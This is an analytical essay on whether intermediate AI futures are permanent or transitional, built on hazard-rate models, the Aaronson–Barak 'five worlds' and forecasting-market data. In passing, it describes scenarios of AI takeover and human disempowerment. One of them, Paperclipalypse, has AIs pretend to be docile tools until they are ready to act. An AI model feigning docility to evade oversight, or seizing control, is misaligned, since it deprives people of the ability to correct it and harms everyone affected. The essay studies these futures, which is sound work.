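# Are Intermediate AI Worlds Lasting or Passing? How the Forecast Depends on the Date

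## What is an intermediate AI world, and when is it an endpoint?

Discussion of advanced artificial intelligence tends to focus on two outcomes, one in which AI kills everyone or ruins the future for good and one in which it brings lasting abundance. Many futures fall between these, with AI changing a great deal, or less than people hoped, and life going on with a mixture of gains and losses. An intermediate AI world ("the middle" for short) is a state of the world with advanced or advancing AI that is neither an existential catastrophe nor secure flourishing. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) gives the usual definition of existential catastrophe: an event that annihilates Earth-originating intelligent life, or that permanently and drastically curtails its potential for desirable development. Secure flourishing is a very good world in no serious danger of losing what it has.

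Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Daniel, both put 75% on an intermediate world in 2035 and divide the other 25% between catastrophe and flourishing in the same way. Ruth thinks people will get used to AI as they got used to electricity, and that this kind of mixed world will last as long as people do. Daniel thinks somebody will build machines far beyond human ability within a century, after which history will go very well or very badly. If they were asked how it all ends, Ruth would still put 75% on an intermediate world, while Daniel would put zero on it.

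Ruth and Daniel share a snapshot probability of 75%, which is the probability that the world is in a given state on a stated date. They disagree about the eventual probability, which is the probability that the world ends in a given state, with no time limit. Ruth thinks the intermediate world is an endpoint, a state that the world never leaves (in probability theory, an "absorbing state"). Daniel thinks it is a transitional state, one that will eventually give way to another. They disagree because they hold different views of the exit rate, or hazard, which is the chance per year of leaving a state, given that the world is still in it. An endpoint has an exit rate that is permanently zero. A state with an exit rate of one in ten thousand a year is not an endpoint, although people living in it would find it hard to tell.

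Some forecasting questions are event-anchored, meaning they count time from an event rather than using a calendar date. The event might be the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though forecasters define it differently. If the question is about the world fifty years after AGI, Ruth and Daniel may well disagree immediately.

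### Three kinds of middle

A muddled world is one in which AI spreads with mixed results and no single decisive event. For example, a hospital might use software that reads scans better than its radiologists did, in a city where similar software has made phone fraud so cheap that nobody answers unknown numbers, under a government that has passed two AI laws and repealed one. *A Medium Scenario* (2025), a blog post that tells one such future as a story, makes nearly the same distinction. In its "low" futures, new AI has little effect. In its "high" futures, superintelligence brings dystopia, utopia or extinction. Its "medium" futures are those where AI has large effects but falls short of superintelligence.

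A multipolar world is one in which several states, firms or AI systems hold power and none can dominate the rest. For example, Washington, Beijing and two or three companies might run AI systems of about equal strength, and each could wreck the others' data centres but would lose its own in the exchange. The opposite is a singleton, a single authority that makes the world's highest-level decisions. A singleton could form if someone gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate everyone else. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) treats the two as the basic types of future after AGI and describes the multipolar type as having a "stable-ish equilibrium", which leaves open how stable it is. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* prefers a spectrum. At one end, a single superintelligent system under one global authority keeps order by surveillance. At the other, AI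 agents, people and hybrids cooperate through shared protocols and norms. Arrangements run by a few governmental bodies fall in between.

An AI system is aligned to the extent that it pursues what people want it to pursue. In a partially aligned world, AI systems serve human interests only in part, or serve only some people's interests. For example, everyone could have a house, a doctor and a pension, while a few hundred unelected people use AI systems that obey only them to decide what others may build or publish. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the computer scientist Boaz Barak's blog, rejects control by AI or by a small unelected group, even if people are materially well off.

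"Muddled" describes how events unfold, "multipolar" describes who holds power, and "partially aligned" describes how good the result is. A world can fit all three labels, so a forecaster can consistently give 50% to a muddled world, 60% to a multipolar one and 40% to a partially aligned one, even though these add up to more than 100%. A world can also fit just one label. For example, a singleton that looks after half of humanity is partially aligned but not multipolar.

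*The Polarity Problem* has a thought experiment that helps separate the distribution of power from alignment. Suppose one in ten new AGIs shares humanity's values. If a single AGI defeats all the others, and alignment doesn't affect which one wins, the world has a 10% chance of an aligned ruler and a 90% chance of a misaligned one. If ten survive side by side, on average one is aligned and nine are not, so the world is both multipolar and partially aligned. The alignment rate is the same in both cases, so it can't determine whether ten surviving AGIs are safer than taking the chance on a single ruler. That depends on how the ten treat each other and everyone else.

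### How good a world is, and how long it lasts

An AI world can be middling without being temporary, and stable without being good. Lists of AI futures often blur these distinctions. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In "Benevolent Dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society under strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. The description covers who rules and whether people like it, but not whether the arrangement lasts ten years or a million. By contrast, permanence is part of the description of "Gatekeeper", in which a superintelligent AI interferes as little as it can while preventing anyone from building another, and technological progress stops for ever.

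Gatekeeper is a fair example of a world that is mediocre and permanent. Robots slightly less clever than people do the chores, nobody has to be miserable, and a whole class of improvements never comes. Bostrom describes a more political version, in which a very stable regime with greatly increased powers of surveillance and population control chooses to keep things as they are. Both are cases of lock-in, where institutions or values become so firmly fixed that they persist for a very long time.

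A good world can be fragile. For example, the multipolar world described above could be rich, free and peaceful, but with a peace that depends on every power correctly judging every other power's intentions, year after year. Most people would be glad to live there, but it would still be an intermediate world because its flourishing would not be secure.

One candidate for a world that is both good and lasting is a happy civilisation that has survived the invention of superintelligence and spread to several solar systems. Bostrom reports the argument that superintelligent planning and the distances between solar systems would by then have made extinction much less likely. But he does not treat an advanced condition as an endpoint by definition. A civilisation could reach it and later fall back, though the yearly chance of that might shrink.

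The remaining worlds are brief and either poor or middling. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* suggests that the world might for a while maintain a global moratorium on AI, or a standoff in which states deter each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. The author doubts that either would delay superintelligence by more than a few decades. The same post allows for a nuclear war that sets civilisation back by decades or centuries, after which humanity would probably face much the same fork again. Bostrom calls a recoverable collapse "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Such a war would be far worse to live through than Gatekeeper, but it might affect the final outcome less.

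The two scales aren't fully independent, because Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes the word "permanently". A Gatekeeper world could be comfortable on every day of its history and still qualify as a catastrophe because of everything that never happens afterwards. How drastic the loss must be depends on ethics. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) points out that some moral theories count the total quality of life across the whole population, while others count the average, or whether humanity survives and flourishes at all. A small contented world that never grows is an enormous loss if we count the total, but there may be little wrong with it if we count the average. The practical solution is to classify a world on a given date by what an observer could see on that date, and to treat its permanence as a separate question.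 A permanently mediocre world is then intermediate on every date, however a philosopher judges its history as a whole.

### The five worlds of Aaronson and Barak

*Five Worlds of AI*, an April 2023 blog post by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, illustrates these distinctions. It sorts AI futures by whether AI fizzles, whether civilisation recognisably continues if it doesn't, and whether the result is good.

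In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls fairly soon and AI resembles nuclear power, with much of its promise unrealised decades later. In Futurama, AI causes a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, but people still use it as a tool, and on the whole it does a lot of good. AI-Dystopia has similar technology but a much worse society, in which surveillance grows, a tiny elite takes the gains, and rulers no longer depend on people who might refuse an order. In Singularia, AIs improve themselves until they are as far beyond humans as humans were beyond *Homo erectus*, and they act like benevolent gods. In Paperclipalypse, AIs become just as advanced, but humanity dies out because they are hostile or indifferent to it.

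Paperclipalypse is a catastrophe and Singularia is flourishing, so the middle ought to be the other three. All three are open to dispute.

In AI-Fizzle, AI has more or less stopped advancing, so one could say that it isn't an AI world at all. When a reader asked where the present belonged, Aaronson answered in the comments that it was by definition closest to AI-Fizzle, since the categories measure how far a future departs from today. He added that anyone who cares most about the pace of progress might pick Futurama or AI-Dystopia, depending on their politics. It seems best to treat AI-Fizzle as an intermediate world, the mildest form of a muddled one, because otherwise a forecast for a near date would have no category for an outcome in which not much happened.

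Aaronson and Barak want regulation in Futurama partly to keep it from becoming AI-Dystopia, so that world is not secure, even if an optimist might already call it flourishing. One commenter thought AI-Dystopia might be worse than Paperclipalypse, and machines that never disobey remove one of the ways tyrannies have ended. If AI-Dystopia lasted forever, many people would count it as a catastrophe rather than an intermediate world.

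Aaronson and Barak concede that some people could call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia, much as some people today see billions lifted out of poverty and others see rising inequality. This disagreement doesn't affect the combined probability of the intermediate worlds, since both are intermediate. Disagreement about where the intermediate worlds end does affect it. Aaronson suggested in the comments that the worlds are points on a continuum, where a sufficiently extreme Futurama is in effect Singularia and a sufficiently extreme AI-Dystopia is in effect Paperclipalypse. So two forecasters with the same picture of 2100 could report quite different probabilities for an intermediate world.

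A reader called Malcolm S pointed out that the five worlds leave out huge change of mixed value, which he thought the most likely kind of huge change. On his chart of the amount of change against its goodness, they cover only little change, moderate change that is good or bad, and huge change that is very good or very bad. Aaronson's February 2024 essay, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, comes close to filling this gap. It describes a future in which AI changes human life perhaps as much as the last 20,000 years did, in ways that are incredibly good, incredibly bad, "or both depending on who you ask". Such a world is also intermediate, so an intermediate world can involve huge change. Barak proposed using economic growth to tell the mild worlds from the extreme ones, but a measure like that wouldn't show whether the change was good or bad.

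Aaronson and Barak's post borrows its form from the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five possible worlds of computational complexity. His worlds correspond to mathematical conjectures, so whichever one is real has always been real and can't change. Aaronson and Barak note that humanity, by contrast, might end up in a mixture of their worlds and "could also shift from one of these worlds to another over time". Each of their worlds is therefore a state that may or may not be an endpoint.

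One of their readers, Jonathan, went further. He asked why capabilities would stay stuck for good, since people would try other approaches after a stall, and proposed treating low, medium and high capability as phases that humanity passes through unless it decides to stop. On this view AI-Fizzle, Futurama and AI-Dystopia are all transitional. Another reader, Tyson, made the weaker claim that even if everyone agreed a fizzle was coming, nobody could prove it would be permanent. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't show that a fizzle must end. Jonathan's view also allows a large exception, a decision to stop. Bostrom argues that such a stop would require enough unwillingness to overcome the momentum of research, a ban that leaves no country or underground movement able to carry on, and a policy that survives for tens of thousands of years.

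The world can also change from one intermediate arrangement to another. If Futurama decays into AI-Dystopia and a later generation reforms it, the world has changed twice but stayed intermediate throughout. The intermediate range can therefore last even if no single arrangement within it does. Baum and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in "status quo", which might mean that conditions stay the same or that trends do. They say it is open to interpretation whether today's civilisation continues that of even twenty or thirty years ago. People who argue about whether the intermediate world lasts should first agree whether they mean one particular arrangement or the entire range between catastrophe and secure flourishing.

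The five worlds have since become forecasting questions. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) resolves at the start of 2050. On the prediction market Manifold, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* runs to 2150, with a note that 2050 may be too early for a correct answer. Both questions still depend on the state of the world at a single date, and even an observer who sees everything visible at that date could misjudge it. In Aaronson and Barak's account of Paperclipalypse, AIs that are not yet ready to act pretend to be docile tools, as in Futurama, so an honest judge would have to record that world as Futurama until they acted.

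## How does the probability of the middle change with the date?

Daniel expects the intermediate world to give way to something else within about a century. To turn that into a probability for a particular date, he needs a model and an exit rate. The simplest model has three states: the middle (M), catastrophe (C) and flourishing (F). The world starts in M. Each year it may move to C, at a rate c, or to F, at a rate f, and it never leaves either.

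### A constant exit rate

Suppose c and f never change. In a very short time dt, a world in the middle leaves with probability (c + f)dt, so the probability that it is still there shrinks by the same fraction in every such interval. That makes the decay exponential:

P(M at t) = exp(−(c + f)t)

Here t is the number of years since the starting date. A fraction c/(c + f) of all departures go to catastrophe, so

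P(C at t) = c/(c + f) × [1 − exp(−(c + f)t)]

As t grows, the exponential shrinks towards zero, and so does the probability of the middle. The probability of catastrophe approaches c/(c + f), and the probability of flourishing approaches f/(c + f).

For example, suppose the world is in the middle at the end of 2026, c is 1% a year and f is 2% a year. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The probability of the middle is then about 76% at the end of 2035, 49% at the end of 2050 and 11% at the end of 2100. The probability of catastrophe is about 8%, 17% and 30% on the same dates, and 33% in the long run. The remaining probability is for flourishing. On average the world stays in the middle for 33 years, and it has an even chance of leaving within 23.

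Daniel expects a one in three chance that things end badly, but his catastrophe figure for 2035 is only 8% because most of the danger in his forecast comes later. Someone who saw only the 2035 figure could wrongly conclude that he is fairly relaxed.

The sum of c and f determines how long the middle lasts, and their ratio determines how likely it is to end in catastrophe. If both rates were half as large, the middle would have a 33% probability at the end of 2100, but the eventual probability of catastrophe would still be one third. Halving only c would cut that eventual probability to 20%. Reducing both rates by the same proportion therefore delays the outcome without improving the odds, unless people use the time to change the ratio. This calculation takes the ratio as given, and explaining it would require examining how intermediate worlds end.

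### When some intermediate worlds are permanent

Esther thinks that half of intermediate worlds are permanent and that the other half have an exit rate of 6% a year. There is only one world, so in practice she gives 50% to its being the permanent kind, and she can't tell by looking. Her formula is

P(M at t) = 0.5 + 0.5 × exp(−0.06t)

This gives the middle a probability of about 79% at the end of 2035, 62% at the end of 2050 and 51% at the end of 2100. Daniel's figures are 76%, 49% and 11%. Esther's and Daniel's forecasts differ by three percentage points for 2035 and by forty for 2100. They start close because Esther's average exit rate is initially half of 6%, or 3%, the same as Daniel's. If her transitional worlds end badly one time in three, as his do, her eventual probability of catastrophe is 17%, half of his.

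Esther's average exit rate falls from 3% to about 2.2% by the end of 2035, 1.1% by the end of 2050 and under 0.1% by the end of 2100. It falls because transitional worlds keep leaving the middle, so permanent worlds make up a growing share of those that remain, even though neither kind has become less likely to leave.

Statisticians know this effect well. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, work through a population in which 80% leave at 6% a year and 20% leave at 1%. The overall rate starts at 5% and falls towards 1%, although no individual's rate ever changes. They also discuss released convicts, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. Each convict may gradually settle down, or there may be two groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, with the incorrigible soon back in prison. Esther's view corresponds to what they call the mover-stayer model, in which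 one group never leaves.

Vaupel and Yashin also show that if the rate for the susceptible group climbs steadily, the overall rate can rise for a while and then fall. Divorce rates, for example, might peak after a few years of marriage even if no marriage ever gets stronger. Likewise, if transitional AI worlds become more likely to end each year as AI improves, the average exit rate could climb for some decades and then drop. Survivors might credit their institutions for the drop even if it happened only because the less stable worlds had already ended.

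The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things, such as books in print, to have more time left the longer they have already lasted. In *The Lindy Effect*, Toby Ord (2023) distinguishes a causal increase in robustness, where the thing itself gets tougher, from an evidential one, where the observer learns that it was probably tough all along. If the world is still in the middle at the end of 2100, Daniel would expect another 33 years on average, as he did in 2026, because his model gives the middle the same chance of ending every year. Esther would be about 99% sure that the middle was permanent, and her change of mind would be purely evidential.

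Ord's main example involves a constant rate that nobody knows. Let Victor think that the exit rate could be anything from 0 to 6% a year, with every value equally likely. Averaging the exponential curves over that range gives

P(M at t) = [1 − exp(−0.06t)] / 0.06t

The probability of the middle is then about 77% at the end of 2035, 53% at the end of 2050 and 22% at the end of 2100. Victor starts with the same average rate as Daniel, but his uncertainty about it doubles his figure for 2100. This is again due to selection. If the rate is really 6%, the world has almost certainly left the middle by 2100, so the cases still in the middle are mostly those with low rates.

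Victor's probability of the middle still falls to zero, though slowly. For large t, his formula is close to 1/(0.06t). Esther puts 50% on a rate of exactly zero, while Victor spreads his probability over a range of rates and puts none on exactly zero. Uncertainty about the rate can make the middle last a very long time, but it can't make it permanent unless some of the probability is on a rate of exactly zero. Ord also shows that this effect fades if the rate has a known minimum. If Victor were certain that the rate was at least 1%, his curve would eventually fall exponentially, like Daniel's.

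### The condition for lasting for ever

The exit rate can also fall because the world really does become more stable. The probability of still being in the middle is then exp(−H), where H is the sum of the exit rates so far (strictly, the area under the rate's curve). If H grows without limit, this probability falls to zero, but if H approaches a finite number, the middle has a positive chance of lasting for ever.

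In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) derives this condition for anything that might last, from a computer file to a civilisation. He counts a thing as surviving as long as it stays in a given state, so the result is easy to apply to the middle. If the yearly chance of survival is constant and below 100%, however close, the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

Suppose the exit rate starts at 3% a year and halves every 20 years. The sum over all time is 0.03 × 20/ln 2, or about 0.87, and exp(−0.87) is about 0.42. The middle therefore has a 42% chance of being permanent, even though the exit rate never reaches zero. Measured in what Eubanks calls "years at risk", the infinite future carries only as much risk as about 29 years at the original 3%.

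The middle can last indefinitely only if the rate falls fast enough. If the rate again starts at 3% but takes 20 years to halve, then 40 years to halve again, then 80, and so on, it still shrinks towards zero. But its sum over time grows without limit, so the middle is certain to end eventually. The table compares this case with the others.

| Exit rate from the middle | End of 2035 | End of 2050 | End of 2100 | After 1,000 years | In the end |
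|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3% (Daniel) | 76% | 49% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Equal chances of zero and 6% (Esther) | 79% | 62% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Constant, somewhere from 0 to 6% (Victor) | 77% | 53% | 22% | 2% | 0% |
| 3%, halving every 20 years | 79% | 61% | 45% | 42% | 42% |
| 3%, each halving taking twice as long as the last | 80% | 62% | 40% | 9% | 0% |

The five rows differ by at most four points in 2035 but by up to fifty in the end. Three are still almost identical in 2050, though one of those three has no permanent middle. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from a 2035 forecast about whether its author thinks the middle will last, and only a little more from a 2050 forecast.

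Eubanks shows that the condition can be surprisingly easy to meet. A file on a hard drive with a 50% chance of failing each year has a 29% chance of lasting for ever if its owner adds another such drive every year and restores any that fail, because the file is then lost only if all the drives fail in the same year. However, the drives have to fail independently. If a disaster (Eubanks's example is a giant comet) has a constant yearly chance of destroying them all together, the file's chance of lasting for ever goes back to zero. Adding a constant 0.1% a year to the rate that halves every 20 years lowers the middle's probability for 2100 only slightly, from 45% to 42%. But because the added risk never shrinks, the probability falls to 15% after a thousand years and 0.3% after five thousand.

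### Recurrent collapse and plateau

Bostrom reached much the same condition by considering civilisation over thousands of years. In *The Future of Humanity* he sorts possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He defines a posthuman condition as a level of technology or wealth that would radically change human life, such as by letting people live for many centuries or run as software. In recurrent collapse and plateau, humanity stays permanently within a fairly narrow band of development. He thinks both become less likely the longer the period considered.

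In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls, people rebuild it, and it falls again without end. Bostrom notes that the cause would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, with none having a realistic chance of counteracting it, yet never kill everybody. Each cycle is also another opportunity for the pattern to end in posthumanity or extinction. If the chance of a break were 10% a cycle, the pattern would have a 35% chance of surviving ten cycles and a 0.5% chance of surviving fifty. Bostrom adds that the pattern is certain to break eventually unless the chance of a break converges to zero fast enough. This is the finite-sum condition, counted in cycles instead of years. If the 10% halved with every cycle, the pattern would have about an 81% chance of going on for ever.

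Baum and colleagues, who studied recovery after catastrophe in detail, give a possible reason why the chance of a breakout could fall like that. They expect, without much confidence, that each successive civilisation would tend to be smaller than the last, mainly because earlier ones had used up the accessible fossil fuels. A smaller and poorer civilisation is presumably less likely to build superintelligence. But Baum and colleagues also think a small, isolated population would be unlikely to avoid a final disaster for thousands or millions of years. The chance of a breakout may therefore fall while the chance of a final disaster rises.

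Bostrom finds a plateau at today's level implausible, since change would have to stop just when it is unusually fast. A plateau at a somewhat higher level needs some explanation for why technology halts there. The laws of physics don't seem to provide one. Difficulty might, but a long series of feasible steps would only delay the result. To halt technology for good, every route to a posthuman condition, through biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI, would have to require enormously complex systems that nobody could build by trial and error or test in parts. The remaining explanation is a permanent decision to stop, but Bostrom points out that a world that enforced the decision by mind control or total surveillance might have changed so much that it was already posthuman.

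Still, he thinks a plateau is more likely to last than recurrent collapse, because a plateau is compatible with complete stasis, for example under a rigid political order. Recurrent collapse rules out stasis, and each cycle brings another chance for the pattern to end, which a static civilisation might be able to avoid.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) dispute analyses that treat stagnation as perfectly safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, a stagnant world remains exposed to it, while a growing one may invent protections and become rich enough to pay for more safety. Stagnation lowers f, the rate of transition to a far better world, but may leave c, the rate of catastrophe, constant. Any constant rate of catastrophe above zero, however small, drives the probability that the middle lasts toward zero over time. Growth may lower c, but it also brings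 nearer the technologies that could end the middle by making the world far better.

Bostrom illustrates the general idea with a traveller. Nobody may know where she will be after an hour, but it may be quite predictable that she will have reached her destination after five. Daniel's model similarly gives almost even odds that the world will have left the middle by 2050, and near certainty that it will have done so two centuries from now. But his model has two possible destinations, and a later date makes him surer that the world will have reached one of them without making him surer which one.

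Bostrom also gives no yearly rate for leaving the middle, though he allows that a few hundred or a few thousand years might be ample for his scenarios to play out. An exit rate of one in ten thousand a year would be consistent with everything he says about the long run, and the probability of still being in the middle at the end of 2100 would then be 99%. So a person can accept his whole argument and still expect their great-grandchildren to live in the middle.

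### Does the status quo persist?

Baum and colleagues ask a similar question about what they call status quo trajectories, in which civilisation stays broadly recognisable to people today. They compare these with catastrophe, technological transformation and expansion into space, and conclude that the status quo is unlikely to persist and that civilisation will probably "either end catastrophically or expand dramatically."

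Their reasons apply over very different timescales. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years, and the record of major extinctions suggests that something would probably end a status quo civilisation before then. Both are good reasons to doubt that the status quo is an endpoint, but they imply such a low yearly chance of leaving it that they make no difference to a forecast for 2100, or for the year 10,000. The evidence relevant to this century is that technology and society are changing fast, and that agriculture and industry have transformed human life before. This evidence is weaker because it consists of a couple of past transitions and a trend.

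They concede that today's civilisation may be tougher than they think, and that radical technology and space travel may be hard to achieve. But they argue that people could as easily overestimate civilisation's durability, because they judge it from the inside, where it may look more solid and less dependent on luck than it is. This is a fair reason for widening the range of exit rates in both directions. It doesn't show which end of the range is right, and Victor's example shows that a wider range by itself keeps more probability in the middle at late dates.

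The "status quo" of Baum and colleagues and Bostrom's "human condition" are also both narrower than the middle, which covers everything between catastrophe and secure flourishing. If people became software, lived for a thousand years and spent that time in an arms race, the world would have left the status quo and the human condition but would still be in the middle. To conclude that the middle won't last, one has to add that radical change leads somewhere secure or somewhere terrible, which may be true but isn't established by either argument.

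### What if the world can come back?

The model assumes that nothing leaves C or F. For catastrophe this is true by definition, since the word covers only permanent losses, but it may not be clear at the time whether a loss is permanent. Baum and colleagues think survivors of a disaster that destroyed both farming and industry would probably redevelop agriculture eventually. They give industry roughly equal chances of returning and of never returning, partly because it has arisen only once, in Britain, perhaps through a coincidence of conditions. An observer in 2100, after such a disaster, couldn't know whether the world was in C or was still in M and going through a setback lasting a few centuries.

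Flourishing is a more serious problem, because an advanced civilisation might fall back, as Bostrom allows. Suppose Daniel's world, after reaching F, has a 0.1% chance each year of slipping back into the middle. His figures for 2100 hardly change. The middle has 12% instead of 11%, and catastrophe still has 30%. But each time the world slips back, it again faces a one-in-three chance of ending in catastrophe. After ten thousand years catastrophe has about 97%, and in the end it has everything, because it is now the only state that nothing leaves. Flourishing has to meet the same condition as the middle does: its own exit rates must have a finite sum. (On the longest view nothing meets it. Baum and colleagues mention that the stars will go out in about a hundred trillion years, so "for ever" has to mean something like "as long as physics allows".)

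### What if nobody knows the rates?

Nobody has seen a world leave the middle, so we can't estimate the chance of leaving from past cases. Ord discusses an old method for such situations, Laplace's law of succession. If something has lasted n years, and every yearly chance of its ending was equally likely beforehand, the chance that it ends next year is 1/(n + 2). The result depends heavily on the year we start counting from. If we count from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the AI world has lasted four years by the end of 2026, and the chance that it ends in the next year is about 17%. If we count from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave the field its name, it has lasted seventy years, and the chance is about 1.4%. Daniel's 3% falls within this range, but the range is too wide to support it much.

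The rates probably aren't constant either. A wave of new AI capability might raise both c and f for twenty years, after which they might settle down. The eventual share of catastrophe would then depend on how c and f compare in the years when most worlds leave the middle, not on a single fixed ratio. If c is high early on and f is high later, many worlds will have fallen into catastrophe before f rises.

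### What if the borders are blurred?

An exit rate assumes that the exit happens at a particular moment, which fits a nuclear war much better than a slow loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints and describes futures by biological survival, the capacity of civilisation and meaningful human agency. People could keep their lives and their cities but lose all meaningful agency. The paper puts gradual, permanent disempowerment without a civilisation-scale catastrophe on a separate branch of its probabilities.

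In the three-state model, that branch must belong to one of the three states. Suppose a quarter of the worlds that Daniel calls intermediate at the end of 2050 are ones in which people have comfortably and irreversibly lost any say over what happens. If he counts them as the middle, he reports 49% for the middle and 17% for catastrophe. If he counts them as catastrophe, he reports 37% and 29%. Both figures change by 12 points, more than any of the gaps between the rows of the table for 2035, even though his beliefs about 2050 are the same.

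## What do forecasts for 2035, 2050 and 2100 show?

We could find out whether real forecasters think like Daniel or like Esther by asking the same people how likely an intermediate world is in 2035, 2050 and 2100. Nobody seems to have done this. The closest substitute is a set of forecasts about the five worlds. Aaronson and Barak declined to assign probabilities to these worlds, but one crowd of forecasters has done so for 2050 and two others have for 2150.

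### The five worlds in 2050 and 2150

By July 2025, 230 people had answered the Metaculus question about 2050. Together they gave 12% to AI-Fizzle, 27% to Futurama and 25% to AI-Dystopia, a total of 64% for the intermediate worlds. They gave 20% to Singularia and 17% to Paperclipalypse.

Two markets on Manifold, where people bet with play money, cover the same worlds in 2150. Manifold's moderators will judge the first, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* A user called tailcalled set up the other, *Which AI future will we get?*, and promises to try to judge it when the time comes. The intermediate worlds add up to 55% in the moderators' market and 51% in tailcalled's. The table shows how these figures have changed as more people took part. All percentages are rounded.

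| Question and number of participants | Fizzle | Futurama | Dystopia | Singularia | Paperclipalypse | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2050 (195) | 30% | 31% | 19% | 13% | 8% | 80% |
| Metaculus, 2050 (220) | 12% | 27% | 23% | 20% | 18% | 62% |
| Metaculus, 2050 (230) | 12% | 27% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 64% |
| Manifold, moderators' market, 2150 (73) | 10% | 30% | 10% | 43% | 7% | 50% |
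| Manifold, moderators' market, 2150 (77) | 10% | 36% | 9% | 38% | 7% | 55% |
| Manifold, tailcalled's market, 2150 (44) | 5% | 18% | 31% | 23% | 22% | 54% |
| Manifold, tailcalled's market, 2150 (51) | 20% | 22% | 9% | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| Manifold, tailcalled's market, 2150 (55) | 1% | 38% | 18% | 34% | 9% | 57% |
| Manifold, tailcalled's market, 2150 (69) | 6% | 36% | 9% | 19% | 30% | 51% |

At face value, these forecasts look like Esther's. If the middle falls to 64% by 2050, its exit rate is just under 2% a year, and at that rate only 10% would be left by 2150. The traders give it more than half in 2150, which implies that the exit rate drops to about 0.2% a year after 2050. That might happen if many intermediate worlds were permanent.

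However, these forecasts come from different people as well as covering different dates, and the forecasts of extinction suggest that the people matter a lot. The Metaculus forecasters gave Paperclipalypse 17% by 2050, while the traders in the moderators' Manifold market gave it 7% by 2150. Extinction by 2050 would also count as extinction by 2150, so nobody could consistently hold both views. Tailcalled's Manifold market covers the same date and the same five worlds as the moderators', but its traders gave Paperclipalypse 30%. If the world is no longer in an intermediate state by 2150, the chance that it has ended badly is about one in six based on the moderators' market and about three in five based on tailcalled's.

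The Metaculus figures also changed a great deal even though the date stayed at 2050. The middle fell from 80% to 62% as the number of forecasters rose from 195 to 220, a bigger change than the gap between Metaculus and either market. If every forecaster counted equally, the 25 newcomers can't have caused this alone. Even if they had all given AI-Fizzle zero, its average would have fallen only from about 30% to 26%, but it fell to 12%. Either many people changed their minds or the site's method gives recent forecasts much more weight.

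Very little trading can move prices on Manifold. Between the two rows for the moderators' market, the middle rose from 50% to 55% while the total traded rose by Ṁ137. Ṁ is Manifold's play money, and new users start with Ṁ1,000. In tailcalled's market, AI-Fizzle fell from 20% to under 1% while about Ṁ350 was traded. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists 117 traders for that market, so its prices have probably changed again since the last row of the table.

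The combined probability of the three intermediate worlds has been steadier than the probabilities of the separate worlds. In tailcalled's market, the total stays between 51% and 57%, while AI-Dystopia ranges from 9% to 31%. Perhaps the traders have a settled view of how likely an intermediate world is, but not of which one. The steadiness could also come from the number of categories. Three of the five worlds are intermediate, so a person with no opinion who divided 100% equally among the five would give the intermediate worlds 60%, whatever the date. All but one of the totals in the table lie between 50% and 64%.

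Traders also have little reason to get the answer right. According to the description of the moderators' market, both 2050 and 2150 are too late for people who bet for profit. When one trader asked why anyone would buy, another replied that the perceived probability might go up later, which is a reason to predict other traders rather than the future of AI. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed an exchange rate between present and future play money, so that someone could tie up $10 now for a bet worth $100 in 2050. One of them asked what the rate would be if Paperclipalypse happened, since no payout would then be worth having. A trader in tailcalled's market saw a similar problem with AI-Dystopia, whose rulers would presumably insist that it was Singularia.

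Judging the result would be a matter of opinion even with honest rulers. tailcalled calls the market "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and intends to use the market's probabilities as a guide to the answer, so traders' confidence in an outcome could help decide the result. If no world fits, tailcalled will choose the closest. Traders have already found cases where this would be necessary. One asked what happens if there are several godlike AIs and only some are benevolent, and another asked whether a third world war that stopped AI research would count as AI-Fizzle. Both could well be intermediate worlds, but a judge might not put the first among the three intermediate options.

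Some traders argue about how long a world could last, although the questions are only about a date. One thought Futurama was overrated because people would not all stop trying to build superintelligence. The same trader thought AI-Dystopia was the most stable world with intermediate AI, since a dictatorship could leave an AI in charge forever. Another expected AI to keep improving, with no moment at which anyone could settle the bet. A third thought AI-Fizzle was priced too low at 1.2%, but reasoned about only the next 25 years in a market that runs to 2150. If other traders also had something like 2050 in mind, the prices don't reliably reflect expectations for the later date.

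### How the danger is spread over the century

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoids one of these problems because the same groups gave forecasts for several dates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it for four months in 2022 with 169 forecasters. Some were experts on particular risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so their estimates of the level of risk are dated, but how they divided that risk between earlier and later decades is still worth looking at.

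In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that the tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked about the same dates and almost the same threshold in a new panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the panel answered in May and June 2026, separately for slow and rapid progress in AI up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks.

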